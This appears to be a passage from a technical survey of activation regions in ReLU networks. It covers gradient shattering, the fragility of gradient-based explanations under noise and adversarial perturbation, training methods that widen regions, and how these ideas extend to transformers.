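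Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that the slope of a random network with one input and one hidden layer approaches Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk, as the number of neurons N grows. Each neuron that switches on adds its own random outgoing weight to the slope. Each weight has variance 1/N, so switching on a fraction q of the neurons changes the slope by a random amount with variance q, however large N is.

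If the spread of the biases stays fixed, doubling the width of such a network halves the typical distance between faces but also makes each jump in the explanation smaller. The total change in the explanation over a given distance stays about the same. A small region radius in a wide network is therefore weak evidence that the explanation changes quickly.

Balduzzi and colleagues also find that the correlation between gradients at two different inputs in a deep random network halves with each layer, so it is 1/2ᴸ after L layers. They assume that half the neurons in each layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both. The gradient is a sum over active routes, and different routes have uncorrelated weights, so the correlation equals the share of active routes that the inputs have in common. Each layer halves that share because only half the neurons that are on for one input are also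 on for the other.

Skip connections preserve more of the shared routes, because they pass values onward regardless of which neurons are on. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated the effect for several designs:

| Random network | Correlation after L layers | With 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| No skip connections | 1/2ᴸ | About 10⁻³⁰ |
| Skip connections | (3/4)ᴸ | About 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Skip connections and batch normalisation | Roughly 1/√L | 0.1 |
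| The same, with each block's contribution multiplied by 0.1 | Roughly 10/√L for large L | 0.7 |

"The Shattered Gradients Problem" uses the term "shattering" for the loss of correlation between gradients at nearby inputs. In its example, a 24-layer network with 200 neurons per layer takes a single number as input, and its gradients at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2 look like white noise. Neighbouring points are 0.016 apart, but the network has 4,800 neurons, so there are probably several regions between them.

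The analysis covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering. The two inputs in the analysis also share only half of their active neurons, whereas inputs on either side of one face share all but one. By the same argument, if two inputs share 99% of their active neurons in every layer, the correlation is 0.97 after 3 layers and 0.61 after 50.

**An estimate for digit images.** The route argument also gives a rough size for one jump. In a random network with 300 neurons per layer, about 150 neurons in each layer are on, and each carries about 1/150 of the active routes. Switching one of them changes the gradient by about √(1/150), or 8%, of its length. The previous section estimated how many neurons random noise would switch in the digit network that Lee and colleagues trained, which has four layers of this width. If the trained network's jumps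 are like those of a random one, the coefficients change as follows:

| Noise per pixel (standard deviation) | Expected switches | Change relative to the gradient's length | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grey level | 1.8 | 11% | 0.99 |
| 1% of the range from black to white | 4.6 | 18% | 0.98 |
| 10% of the range | 46 | 55% | 0.85 |

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of coefficients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. By this estimate, adding noise of one grey level to a digit usually means its explanation is no longer guaranteed to be exact, but most of the explanation stays the same.

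### Evidence that neighbouring maps are alike

Zhang and Wu directly tested how similar nearby regions are, following the same random paths from 1,000 test digits that they had used to count regions. In each region a path entered, they calculated the gradient of the difference between the two highest class scores and compared it with the same gradient at the digit. The cosine similarities were high, and batch normalisation lowered them slightly. Tests on CIFAR-10 photographs with small convolutional networks gave similar results, except that dropout also lowered the similarities.

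These paths ended only 0.1 from the digit, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. A random step of that length changes a typical pixel by slightly less than one grey level. If each neuron switches as often as in Lee and colleagues' network, such a step switches only about four of the 3,072 neurons. In a random network of the same size, four switches would change the gradient by about 9% of its length, leaving the cosine similarity between the old and new gradients above 0.99. High similarity at this distance therefore doesn't show that training makes neighbouring regions more alike.

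Gamba and colleagues studied longer paths, made of straight lines connecting each of 1,024 training images to copies of itself shifted by up to a few pixels. Along each line, they counted the regions and measured the area between the network's output and a straight line joining the outputs at the two ends. If the map were nearly the same in every region, the area would be close to zero however many regions there were.

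Gamba and colleagues found that the number of regions was only weakly correlated with this area, with rank correlations from −0.15 to 0.27 across the networks they tested. They also trained ResNet18 networks of increasing width on photographs, 20% of which had wrong labels. The number of regions rose steadily with width, but the area peaked at the width where the network could first fit all the training labels, and then fell. They conclude that neighbouring regions in the widest networks are more similar.

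However, their measure compares outputs, which can stay close to a straight line while the coefficients vary. For example, a zigzag whose slope alternates between 1 and −1 every 0.001 units stays within 0.001 of a flat line, but its exact local explanation reverses sign at every corner. The small areas show that a single affine map would predict the outputs well along these paths, but not that the regions have similar coefficients.

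*Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* reports that the affine maps of several digit networks could be grouped around as few as one or ten centres while preserving much of the accuracy. The exception was a ResNet, which is surprising because skip connections make gradients more alike in random networks. Accuracy is a lenient test, though, because a single linear classifier already recognises most MNIST digits.

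*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of regions in networks that model chemical processes. The method shifts the biases of neurons that almost never switch, so that they stop switching, and merges neurons that switch together. Solving an optimisation problem that contained three of these networks then took 40% to 50% less time, and the solutions were within 1% of the reference. Many of the original boundaries therefore had little effect on the outputs that mattered for this problem, though they may still have affected the coefficients.

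### Evidence that explanations change

Explanations changed much more in experiments on larger photographs. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested SqueezeNet, a compact convolutional network, on 512 correctly classified images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each image, they ranked the pixels by importance, altered the image without changing its predicted class, and ranked the pixels again.

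Randomly raising or lowering every pixel by 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 left, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. This held for plain gradients, for integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a line from a reference image to the input, and for DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image. The random changes altered local details of the importance maps but left their overall shape largely intact.

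Changes designed to disrupt the explanation had a much larger effect. In one example, the network correctly classified a picture of a trailer truck before and after the change, but the most important pixels moved from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt, which makes sense because averaging over many regions smooths out individual jumps.

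An attacker cannot use the derivative of the coefficients to find such changes in a ReLU network, because the coefficients are constant within a region and their derivative is zero. Ghorbani and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, to design the altered image, and then tested that image on the original network.

Lee and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the most successful candidates and combines them at random. They tested an 18-layer residual network on 1,024 photographs from Caltech-256, a dataset with 256 classes. Each colour value could change by at most 8/256. They measured how much the gradient of the correct class's score changed by summing the absolute changes in all 268,203 coefficients.

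| Photographs | Average change under random noise | Largest change found |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 584 | 841 |
| Median | 777 | 1,118 |
| 75th percentile | 1,042 | 1,478 |
| Maximum | 3,667 | 5,474 |

Only 42 of the 1,024 images that produced the largest changes in the gradient received a different label from the original, so large gradient changes seldom came with a new label. This does not mean that the predictions were hard to change, because the search was for changes in the gradient, not in the class.

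The median of 1,118 is hard to interpret on its own because Lee and colleagues do not report the size of the original gradients. It equals an average change of about 0.004 per coefficient, which could be a small or large fraction of a typical coefficient. Their pictures of individual gradients suggest a large fraction, since the ordinary network's maps changed visibly in both shape and intensity.

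Random noise produced about 70% of the largest change the search found. This may be because noise had already replaced much of the original gradient, leaving little for a search to add. The search may also have been weak. It kept 4,800 candidates for 30 rounds, a small sample of a space with 268,203 dimensions, so the true maximum could be much higher.

In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) still identify irregular gradients as the root cause of unstable explanations. They tested explanation methods on eleven convolutional and transformer networks, including ResNet101, which uses ReLU. Their method follows a path from a reference image to the input and divides each change in the output among the pixels. It gives more weight to pixels with larger squared gradients, but a setting called the temperature limits how unequal the weights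 can be.

The resulting explanations were on average about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method, and up to four orders of magnitude more stable than integrated gradients. A high temperature could make explanations stable just by giving every pixel the same weight, so useful explanations also have to identify influential pixels. On ResNet101, restoring pixels in the order these explanations ranked them raised the network's confidence almost as well as using the best competing method's ranking (0.489 compared with 0.492).

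These explanations are more stable because they summarise the gradients differently, but the network's own coefficients still jump at every face. The paper's main stability theorem assumes a limit on how fast the gradient can change with the input. No such limit exists where a ReLU network's gradient jumps, so Myana and colleagues discuss ReLU networks separately.

### Why the findings differ

The experiments on photographs involve far more crossings than those on digits. Zhang and Wu's longest steps change a typical digit pixel by about 0.0036 on the 0-to-1 scale. Lee and colleagues' random noise changes a typical photograph pixel by about 0.018, and Ghorbani and colleagues' by about 0.031, roughly five and nine times as much. The photograph networks are also far larger. An 18-layer residual network applies ReLU to about four million numbers for each 299-pixel-wide photograph, compared with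 3,072 in Zhang and Wu's digit network.

Depth probably contributes too. Zhang and Wu's networks have three or four hidden layers, and they note that the similarity between nearby gradients falls quickly in deeper networks. Skip connections should slow this decline, but the Caltech-256 results show that they do not prevent large changes. No experiment here varies depth and skip connections in trained networks while holding the step fixed, so their separate effects on real explanations are unknown.

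How much the explanation changes depends on the direction of the step. A random step crosses whichever region boundaries lie in its path, whereas an attacker can choose the crossings where the explanation changes most and combine changes that reinforce one another. Zhang and Wu's paths keep the class scores of the digit's own affine map constant, so they leave out the directions that matter most to the original explanation.

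Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that changes an explanation fastest with the direction that changes the prediction score fastest, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and a network retrained with softplus. They found that the two could be nearly perpendicular, which explains how an attacker can change an explanation while barely affecting the score. This doesn't indicate a special relationship between the directions, since unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

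The same change in the coefficients can look small when measured by cosine similarity and large when measured by the overlap between the top-ranked pixels. SqueezeNet's input has about 50,000 pixels, so the top 1,000 are the top 2%. If the coefficients followed a normal distribution, a cosine similarity of 0.75 would keep only about 30% of those pixels in the top 2%. Two unrelated explanations would share about 2% of their top pixels. An overlap just under 30% is therefore compatible with coefficients that still point in broadly the same direction, which may be why the maps kept their overall shape under random noise.

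**Coefficients and outputs.** *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that ReLU networks have stable predictions but unstable explanations because the prediction is piecewise linear while the gradient is piecewise constant. It also states that a small perturbation can change an explanation by an arbitrarily large amount. That can be true across different networks, but the change in any one network's gradient is bounded because the network has a finite number of regions.

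For smooth networks, the corresponding quantity is curvature. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) shows that in a one-layer model, the stability of the gradient depends on the size of the weights and the maximum curvature of the activation function. ReLU has no curvature except at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. A ReLU network therefore bends only at the faces of its regions, and the jump in the gradient at each face measures how much it bends there.

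A large change in an explanation's coefficients may have little effect on the outputs they predict. Suppose the coefficients change by the vector Δ, and every colour value in the input is raised or lowered by ε. The old and new coefficients give predictions that differ by ε‖Δ‖₁ for the worst choice of signs, but typically by only ε‖Δ‖₂ if the signs are random. For a photograph with 268,203 values, the worst case can be up to 518 times as large as the typical one.

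An explanation can thus still help predict the effect of random noise after it has become unreliable about individual pixels. Someone who wants to know which pixels mattered needs the coefficients to be stable. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show why a gradient at a single point isn't enough. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that could have produced it. They prove that a gradient is not informative when the function could be any differentiable one, but that it can be if it is guaranteed to hold in a neighbourhood of the input.

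## Training experiments that make regions larger or smaller

In small networks, training can widen the regions around real inputs by a factor of ten or more. Lee and colleagues added a penalty on neurons that are close to switching, which raised the median ℓ₂ region radius around MNIST test digits from 0.0006 to 0.0092 with no loss of accuracy. Ordinary training changes region sizes much less. None of the experiments below measured a wider radius in a large network.

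### How regions change during ordinary training

Hanin and Rolnick found that regions around data first expand and then contract during training. The average distance to the nearest boundary rises quickly early in training and then falls more slowly, while the number of regions along a line through a training image dips and then recovers. Both changes are small, and the distance stays close to 1/N throughout. They suggest that a network learns general patterns while its regions grow and memorises individual examples while they shrink, but call this speculation.

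Zhu and colleagues found that the distance between training points and region boundaries rose and then fell during training, as Hanin and Rolnick also saw. They state in their summary that boundaries tend to move away from training points, which better fits another of their results. The number of training images with only one region within a distance of 0.4 almost always grew until training converged, though it sometimes fell slightly just before. Their networks were tiny and trained for only 20 epochs, or passes through the training data.

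Much longer training may add a third phase. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here Is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) studied grokking, in which a network starts to perform well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. They found that region boundaries eventually move away from the training points and concentrate near the decision boundary. The late contraction in the shorter experiments could be a middle phase that those experiments were too brief to get past, in which case the findings would not conflict. The results are not directly comparable, however, because Humayun and colleagues measured the density of regions near the data, not the region radius.

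The on/off states at real inputs usually settle before the weights do. In *Regime Change Hypothesis*, Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) recorded the share of neurons that switched at a fixed set of validation inputs after each training step, along with the average change in the weights. They rescaled both curves to a common range and compared their averages. The neurons' curve had the lower average in 17 of 18 combinations of network and dataset, so switching decreased sooner. The exception was a fully connected network trained on MNIST. The weights' average was between 0.7 and 12 times the neurons' average across all 18 combinations, but only 1.05 to 1.23 times for the other three fully connected networks.

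These results concern whether neurons switch at the input, not how far the input is from the region's edges. An input's activation pattern changes during training only when an edge passes over the input, so edges can move closer or further away without changing the pattern. The exception also matters because most measurements of region size come from fully connected networks trained on MNIST.

### Batch normalisation, dropout and learning rate

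Standard training choices can change regions a great deal without changing accuracy much. Zhang and Wu trained the same digit network with and without batch normalisation and dropout, at learning rates (which set the size of each weight update) of 0.001 and 0.0001. The table gives each network's test accuracy and Zhang and Wu's informal measure of region size, the average distance from a digit to the furthest of its region's most confident points. Pixel values range from −1 to 1.

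| Training method | Larger learning rate | Smaller learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.8%, 26.35 | 98.0%, 23.81 |
| Batch normalisation | 97.9%, 14.90 | 98.3%, 7.61 |
| Dropout | 97.5%, 25.28 | 98.2%, 25.41 |

Batch normalisation cut this distance by 43% at the larger learning rate and by 68% at the smaller one. It also produced the smallest inradii. Batch normalisation only re-parameterises the weights, so the smaller regions must come from the different weights reached in training.

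Dropout barely changed the distance, but it made regions at the decision boundary narrower. The directions of the switching surfaces may explain how a region can narrow without getting shorter. Zhang and Wu found that dropout makes the surfaces around a digit more nearly parallel, and parallel surfaces can cut space into thin slices that remain long in every other direction. They also found that batch normalisation makes the surfaces closer to perpendicular, and perpendicular surfaces limit a region in many directions at once.

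The larger learning rate made inradii more varied, but it had less effect with batch normalisation. None of these measures is the region radius, so the experiment doesn't show how much batch normalisation shortens the guaranteed range of an explanation.

### Supervised and self-supervised training

Self-supervised training uses images without labels. In one common form, contrastive learning, the network learns to represent two altered copies of the same image similarly and other images differently. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* compares seven training methods, using the same main network for each. The experiments count regions in a two-dimensional slice of MNIST space that passes through images of a 0, a 1 and a 2.

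| Method | Labels used | Accuracy | Regions in the slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | Yes | 88.0% | 12,817 |
| Supervised contrastive | Yes | 85.6% | 11,349 |
| Triplet loss | Yes | 85.3% | 7,365 |
| SimCLR | No | 83.5% | 4,297 |
| SimSiam | No | 79.2% | 3,653 |
| BYOL | No | 67.7% | 3,730 |
| MoCo | No | 66.4% | 8,731 |

The classifier has three times as many regions as SimCLR, a contrastive method, but it is also 4.5 percentage points more accurate. Earlier in training, the supervised contrastive network had 7,200 regions and an accuracy of 83.7%, almost the same as SimCLR's. At nearly equal accuracy, then, it had 1.7 times as many regions as SimCLR. A region with 1.7 times the area is about 1.3 times as wide.

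Region counts do not divide cleanly by whether a method uses labels. MoCo, which is also contrastive and uses no labels, has more regions than the triplet-loss network and is much less accurate. The gap between the classifier and SimCLR was much larger on images of clothing, with 78,178 regions for the classifier and 8,080 for SimCLR, and accuracies of 80.1% and 75.7%. All the digit accuracies are low for MNIST, about ten points or more below Lee and colleagues' ordinary network. The slice also runs between digits of different classes, so most of it is not close to any real image.

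One of the paper's tests shows why region counts should be reported with accuracy. SimSiam trains a network to match two copies of an image without pushing other images away. An extra component keeps the network from giving every image the same representation. Without that component, only about 5% of the initial regions remained after 150 training steps. Wide regions can therefore be a sign that a network no longer distinguishes its inputs. A network whose weights are all zero has a single region and an explanation that is exact everywhere, but it gives the same output for every input.

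### A loss that widens regions

Lee and colleagues wanted wide regions in a network that still classifies well. The direct way is to subtract the region radius from the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − λ · minimum over neurons of |zᵢ| / ‖gᵢ‖₂

Here zᵢ is a neuron's pre-activation at a training example, gᵢ is its gradient, and λ sets how much the radius counts. This loss is hard to optimise. Only the neuron nearest to switching affects the minimum, and the ratio can grow without limit as a gradient shrinks towards zero. Lee and colleagues reach a smoother loss in four steps:

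1. Require |zᵢ| to be at least 1 for every neuron and training example. If no pre-activation is exactly zero, rescaling can achieve this. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant, changes neither the network's output nor the neuron's distance from switching.
2. Replace |zᵢ| with 1 in the ratio. Since |zᵢ| is at least 1, the result, 1/‖gᵢ‖₂, is a lower bound on the neuron's distance.
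3. Minimise the largest ‖gᵢ‖₂² instead of maximising the smallest 1/‖gᵢ‖₂. Replace the strict requirement on |zᵢ| with a hinge penalty, C · max(0, 1 − |zᵢ|), which falls to zero once |zᵢ| reaches 1.
4. Average the penalty over many neurons instead of taking only the largest, so that each training step moves more than one edge. The best digit networks used all the neurons.

With all the neurons included, the final loss is

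loss = classification loss + λ · average over neurons of [‖gᵢ‖₂² + C · max(0, 1 − |zᵢ|)].

Lee and colleagues call their loss ROLL, for "robust local linearity". It resembles the loss of a support vector machine, a classifier that places a flat boundary as far as possible from the data. In ROLL, the boundaries are the neurons' switching surfaces, and the loss needs no labels to move them away from the data.

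In the three-neuron network, the input (1, 0.5) gives pre-activations of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 and squared gradient lengths of 2, 2 and 10. With C = 1, the penalties are 2.5, 2.5 and 10.8. The neuron nearest to switching, z₃, has the largest penalty. However, halving its incoming weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weight would reduce its penalty to 3.4 without moving any region's edges. A lower penalty therefore doesn't prove that the regions are wider, so the radii have to be measured after training.

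**Results on digits.** The table compares the ordinary network with two ROLL networks of the same size. The last two columns show how often random noise would switch at least one neuron, estimated as before using each network's median radius.

| Training | Accuracy | Median ℓ₁ radius | Median ℓ₂ radius | No switch under noise of one grey level | No switch under noise of 1% of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
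| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0053 | 0.0006 | 16% | 1% |
| ROLL, C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0530 | 0.0092 | 89% | 74% |
| ROLL, C = 1 | 97% | 0.1593 | 0.0297 | 96% | 91% |

At equal accuracy, the median ℓ₂ radius grew about 15-fold. With accuracy one percentage point lower, it was about 50 times as large as in the ordinary network, but in that lower-accuracy network a 1 and a 7 could share a region. By this estimate, an explanation that usually fails under noise of one grey level usually holds after widening the regions.

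The larger radii are still small compared with deliberate changes to an image. The largest median, 0.0297, is about a quarter of the length of a one-grey-level change in every pixel, and a tenth of the ℓ₂ attack budget of 0.3. The ℓ₁ radii grew less than the ℓ₂ radii, by factors of 10 and 30, so the neurons closest to switching probably respond to fewer pixels than before.

Lee and colleagues also tested a faster version of the loss. The squared gradient length in the loss is a sum with one term per input value. The faster version calculates the terms for a few randomly chosen pixels and scales up their sum, which gives the right answer on average. With three of the 784 pixels per step, training took about 2.3 times as long as usual, compared with about 20 times for the full loss, and gave similar accuracy and radii.

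In the speaker-identification network, ROLL raised the median ℓ₂ radius from 0.00006 to 0.0002 at 98% accuracy, and to 0.0012 at 97%. Lee and colleagues tuned these networks on the test recordings, so the figures may be optimistic.

The effect was much smaller in the 18-layer network for Caltech-256 photographs, where Lee and colleagues compared gradients instead of radii. ROLL lowered the median change in the gradient by about 6%, both for random noise and for the worst input change their search found. Accuracy rose slightly, from 80.7% to 80.8%. The 6% reduction may not reflect wider regions at all, because the loss also penalises large gradients directly, and a network with smaller gradients would show smaller absolute changes even if its explanations were no more stable.

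ROLL can also widen regions by flattening the network. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the direct version of the loss enlarged the regions around the training points, while the relaxed version enlarged regions across the whole space. The relaxed version also created a central region where the output's gradient is zero, which lets the gradient change direction more smoothly. In that region, the exact explanation gives both inputs a coefficient of zero.

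### Pushing away region edges and decision boundaries

Croce and colleagues widen regions for a different purpose, which is to prove that small changes to an input cannot change its class. Their penalty for each training example is

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D).

As before, d_B is the region radius and d_D is the distance to the decision boundary of the local affine map, except that d_D is now negative if the network misclassifies the example. γ_B and γ_D are target distances. Each term falls steadily as its distance grows and reaches zero at the target, so training doesn't keep widening regions that are already wide enough. Misclassified examples always incur a penalty because their d_D is negative.

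In practice, the method averages the penalty over several of the nearest edges and decision boundaries, and gradually uses fewer of them as training proceeds. Unlike ROLL, it applies to any of the three norms.

The first term raises d_B, which makes it more likely that d_D is no larger than d_B and therefore exact. The table shows how often this was true for test images, using the ℓ₂ norm.

| Images and network | Test error, ordinary | Test error, with the penalty | Exact distance known, ordinary | Exact distance known, with the penalty |
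|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 1 hidden layer | 12.27% | 11.15% | 1.12% | 99.97% |
| Traffic signs, 10 hidden layers | 11.28% | 12.82% | 0.14% | 94.86% |
| Clothing, 1 hidden layer | 9.61% | 10.22% | 0.37% | 11.22% |
| Clothing, 10 hidden layers | 10.53% | 11.73% | 0.04% | 9.90% |
| Digits, 1 hidden layer | 1.59% | 1.51% | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| Digits, 10 hidden layers | 1.81% | 1.87% | 0.02% | 0.06% |

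The one-layer traffic-sign network, which has 1,024 neurons, has by far the largest inferred region radii in these experiments. For nearly every test image, the region radius is at least as large as the distance to the decision boundary. That distance averages at least 0.69 over the first 1,000 test images, so the average region radius must also be about 0.69 or more. For a typical image, the exact explanation of the prediction holds at every point closer than the nearest decision boundary. The network also makes fewer errors than its ordinary counterpart.

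The training was not comparably successful on digits. Their decision boundaries may be too far away, since an attack on the one-layer network needed changes averaging 1.69 in length, and a region could become much wider without reaching that far. We cannot tell from Croce and colleagues' results how wide the digit regions became.

To separate the effects of the two terms, Croce and colleagues also trained networks with only the penalty on decision boundaries, choosing networks with similar test errors. Adding the region term raised the provable average distance to the decision boundary in all six comparisons, including from 0.13 to 0.68 for the ten-layer clothing network. The smallest changes found by an attack did not consistently become larger. Wider regions therefore made robustness easier to prove, but this comparison doesn't show that they made the networks harder to attack.

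Proofs become easier when fewer neurons might switch within the allowed change, because the software has to consider both states of each one that might. Croce and colleagues gave an exact solver up to two minutes for each of 1,000 digit images, with every pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1. For an ordinary convolutional network, the solver ran for almost 2,000 minutes and settled 1% of the images. With the penalty, it took 35 to 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3%. This is indirect evidence that the penalty also keeps many neurons in a convolutional network from switching near the data, though some may still switch.

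Training convolutional networks to resist ℓ∞ changes reduced their accuracy more on harder tasks. The last column gives an upper bound on the error that any attack within the size limit could cause. For the ordinary networks, this bound was between 99.5% and 100%, so it guarantees almost nothing.

| Images | ℓ∞ budget | Test error, ordinary | Test error, with the penalty | Largest possible error under attack, with the penalty |
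|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.1 | 0.9% | 1.7% | 6.0% |
| Clothing | 0.1 | 9.5% | 14.5% | 33.6% |
| Traffic signs | 4 grey levels | 7.1% | 13.3% | 49.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 grey levels | 24.6% | 34.6% | 61.0% |

The region term may not cause all of this loss of accuracy, because the penalty also moves decision boundaries. In the ℓ₂ experiments, convolutional networks lost less accuracy on digits, clothing and traffic signs, but Croce and colleagues could find the exact distance for fewer than 0.1% of the images.

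### Fewer neurons and fewer regions

Removing boundaries from a trained network can also make its regions larger. Plate and colleagues do this by shifting the biases of some neurons and merging other neurons, then adjusting the next layer's biases to cancel the average error.

Plate and colleagues tested the method on networks with two inputs and five layers of 25 neurons, trained to reproduce a smooth surface with several peaks and valleys. The method took less than three seconds and reduced the average number of regions from 6,717 to 5,670, or by 16%. The average error rose from 0.023 to 0.101. They did not measure radii, but 16% fewer regions in two dimensions means the average region is only about 9% wider. This gain is very small compared with ROLL's, because the method is designed to speed up optimisation rather than to move edges away from particular inputs.

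Training a smaller network to imitate the original worked better but took almost 13 minutes. With 20 neurons per layer instead of 25, the imitating networks had 4,321 regions on average and an error of only 0.035. The 36% reduction in regions is expected if their number grows with the square of the number of neurons, as the theory for random networks suggests for two inputs. Using fewer neurons may therefore be the simplest way to widen regions, but if the radius follows the 1/N rule, making it 15 times larger would require a fifteenth of the neurons.

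When Plate and colleagues trained the same networks with a small penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, the average number of regions rose from 6,717 to 8,560. Patel and Montúfar's upper bound might suggest a fall instead, but it only limits how many boundaries small weights allow near the data, and the number can still rise as the weights shrink. The comparison covers only five networks of each kind and counts regions over the whole input range, so penalties on weights could still widen regions around real data in other settings.

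### Limits of wider regions

All of these methods produce a different network. A wide region in a ROLL network guarantees an explanation of that network's prediction, even if the original network makes the same prediction for other reasons. Someone building a network can therefore train it for wider regions, but this cannot extend the exact explanations of a network already in use.

The clearest evidence for larger radii comes from fully connected networks with about a thousand neurons and a speech network with 512. Croce and colleagues' faster proofs suggest that the benefit extends to small convolutional networks, although accuracy on colour photographs falls considerably. For the 18-layer network, the only evidence is the 6% reduction in gradient change. A convincing test at that scale would compute radii for at least a sample of photographs and compare networks with equal accuracy. It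 would also measure changes in the explanation relative to the size of its coefficients, so that a network could not appear more stable just because its gradients had shrunk.

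## Region size in large networks and language models

Researchers have published exact region radii for networks with about a thousand neurons, but apparently not for large image classifiers or language models. The evidence for large models consists of extrapolations, counts of neurons that switch, and measurements of a different kind of region, in which a model's output barely changes. Most language models have no exact activation regions, because parts of them are not piecewise linear.

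### Why exact radii are scarce

An exact radius requires every neuron's gradient, which Lee and colleagues found too computationally demanding for their 18-layer residual network. That network has 268,203 input values and about four million neurons, so a single radius depends on about a trillion gradient entries, which would occupy more than four terabytes as 32-bit numbers. A program would have to recompute them for each photograph.

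An upper bound on the region radius takes much less computation than the exact value. The radius cannot exceed any one neuron's distance from switching, which can be computed with a single backward pass. Neurons with pre-activations closest to zero are the natural ones to sample. Such a sample could show that a radius is tiny, but it could never guarantee how far an explanation holds, because a neuron outside the sample might be closer to switching.

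### Extrapolating to a million neurons

In small MNIST networks with N neurons, Hanin and Rolnick measured an average ℓ₂ distance to the nearest region boundary of 0.4/N to 1.5/N. Extrapolating that range to a network of a million neurons would give an average distance of 0.0000004 to 0.0000015.

These distances are close to the limits of ordinary computer precision. Just above 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00000012 apart, and the extrapolated distance is only 3 to 13 times that spacing. Many large networks run on 16-bit numbers, whose spacing just above 1 is about 0.001 or 0.008, depending on the format. Both spacings are at least 600 times the extrapolated distance. Two machines that round differently could therefore produce different activation patterns for the same photograph.

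As with noise, comparing lengths alone exaggerates the effect of rounding, because rounding errors point in a nearly random direction. If a photograph has 268,203 colour values just below 1, rounding them to 32 bits moves it by about 0.000009, which is 6 to 22 times the extrapolated distance. By the earlier estimate for random noise, errors of this size would switch a neuron in only about 1% of photographs.

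In large networks, the radius could be larger or smaller than the 1/N rule predicts. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at neighbouring positions, so more of its neurons may switch together, which would make the radius larger. Training on a harder task could steepen the neurons' gradients, which would make the radius smaller.

### Which parts of a transformer are piecewise linear

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, write the effect of one layer as

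new stream = old stream + attention update + feed-forward update.

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately, much like a small network of the kind described so far.

| Part of the transformer | Piecewise linear in its own input? |
|---|---|
| Adding an update to the stream | Yes |
| Feed-forward layer with ReLU | Yes, with exact activation regions |
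| Feed-forward layer with a smooth activation function | No, because its slope changes continuously |
| Normalisation, which rescales the stream | No, because it divides by a quantity that depends on the input |
| Attention | No, because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and applies softmax |
| Final layer, before softmax | Yes |

A feed-forward layer usually has one hidden layer, so each neuron's gradient is its row of weights. With ReLU, the exact region radius can then be calculated in one pass. But this radius applies to the layer's own input, which attention and normalisation have already transformed, so it does not correspond to an exact affine region in the model's input. Text also cannot be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, because the smallest edit replaces, adds or removes a whole token. Distance therefore makes sense only for the numbers that represent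 the tokens.

**Smooth activation functions.** Most modern transformers do not use ReLU. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) names GELU and SiLU as the usual choices. GELU multiplies its input u by the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. Far from zero it behaves almost like ReLU, with a slope of 1.01 at u = 3 and −0.01 at u = −3. But its slope is 1.08 at u = 1 and isn't constant over any interval, so an affine explanation is exact only at a point.

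Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, describe the regions of such networks as having curved or blurred edges. They cite earlier work that replaces each on/off state with a probability and the local affine map with a weighted average of several maps.

An attention head gives every available token a score, converts the scores into weights with softmax, and takes a weighted average. Su and Liu (2026) show in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* that flat-sided regions appear in the limit where the token with the highest score gets all the weight. At ordinary settings, the same token still has the largest weight in each region, and the difference between smooth and all-or-nothing attention shrinks exponentially with distance from the region's edges. With two tokens, a score gap of 2 gives the leading token 88% of the weight, and a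 gap of 10 gives it 99.995%.

Ma and Wolfinger show that a language model's last layer divides its input space into convex cells. In each cell, one token has the highest score. The cells are exact whatever activation function the model uses. However, they are regions of equal prediction rather than activation regions, and the computation from the prompt to this layer is still not piecewise linear.

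### Boundary counts in larger models

Black and colleagues counted region boundaries in InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier that uses ReLU. They treated the numbers entering a hidden layer as the input and recorded which neurons from that layer onward were on. At one late layer, this input has 40,768 dimensions. For pairs of images, they counted the neurons that were on for one image and off for the other, then divided that count by the distance between the two inputs to the layer.

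In the trained network, but not the untrained one, this density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The difference was statistically clear but small, with the same-class density still above 80% of the average over all pairs. The difference was larger in layers closer to the output. Özkan and Hirsch's much smaller network for tumour records showed a similar pattern, so the effect of class on region boundaries seems to extend to larger networks.

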